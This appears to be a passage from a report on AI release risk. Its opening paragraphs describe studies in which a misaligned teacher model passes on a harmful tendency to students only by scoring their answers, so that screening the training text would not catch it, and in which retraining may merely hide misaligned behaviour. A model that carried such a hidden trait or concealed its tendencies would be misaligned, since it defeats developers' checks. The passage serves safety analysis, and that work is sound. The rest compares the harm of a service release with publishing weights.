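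Harmful tendencies can also spread this way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used models trained to give bad advice as teachers on harmless questions. The students picked up the tendency even when they wrote all the answers themselves and the teacher only scored them. A developer that screened the training text for harmful content would therefore have found nothing to remove. The team used LoRA for these models, so Nief and colleagues' objection may apply.

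The student models in these experiments started from the same model as their teachers, as a company's successive models often do. OpenAI, for example, hopes to reuse the base model of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. To be able to undo a flaw, a developer would need records of which model wrote or scored which training data.

Retraining may also help. When Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good examples from almost any subject, harmful answers fell to nearly zero. But they judged the models only by their answers, so the tendency to give harmful ones may only have been hidden, as knowledge is after unlearning.

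### Which steps need the strictest check

Suppose a dangerous model does harm at a steady rate. If its developer offers it only as a service, notices the danger after nine days, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack, and withdraws it a day later, the harm lasts ten days. If the developer publishes the weights and they stay useful to attackers for two years, the harm lasts 73 times as long. A developer that would accept a 1 percent chance of danger when offering the model as a service should therefore accept only about a 0.014 percent chance when publishing the weights.

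The difference is smaller if someone else would publish an equally dangerous model four months later anyway. Publication then adds about 120 days of harm, 12 times as much as the service. Publication still calls for a far stricter check, and every developer that reasons this way makes such models more likely to arrive early.

| Step | What the developer can still stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
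| Training in isolation | The run | Little, if the isolation holds |
| Offering a model as a service | Access | Advice and code that people have already used |
| Letting agents act on outside systems | The agents | Whatever they changed, copied or broke |
| Training a successor on a model's output | The successor's training | Possibly a hidden trait in later models |
| Publishing weights | Nothing | Every copy |

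Publishing weights therefore deserves the strictest check. Any training run that would teach a model a dangerous ability deserves the next strictest, because the model's weights could be stolen and unlearning may only hide the ability. Giving agents access to outside systems ranks third. Offering a model as a service needs a lighter check, as long as the developer monitors it and keeps the previous version ready to replace it.

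A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could first offer the model as a service and look for misuse. That would not reveal what attackers could do by training the model further, so the developer should try this itself before publishing the weights. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's High threshold.
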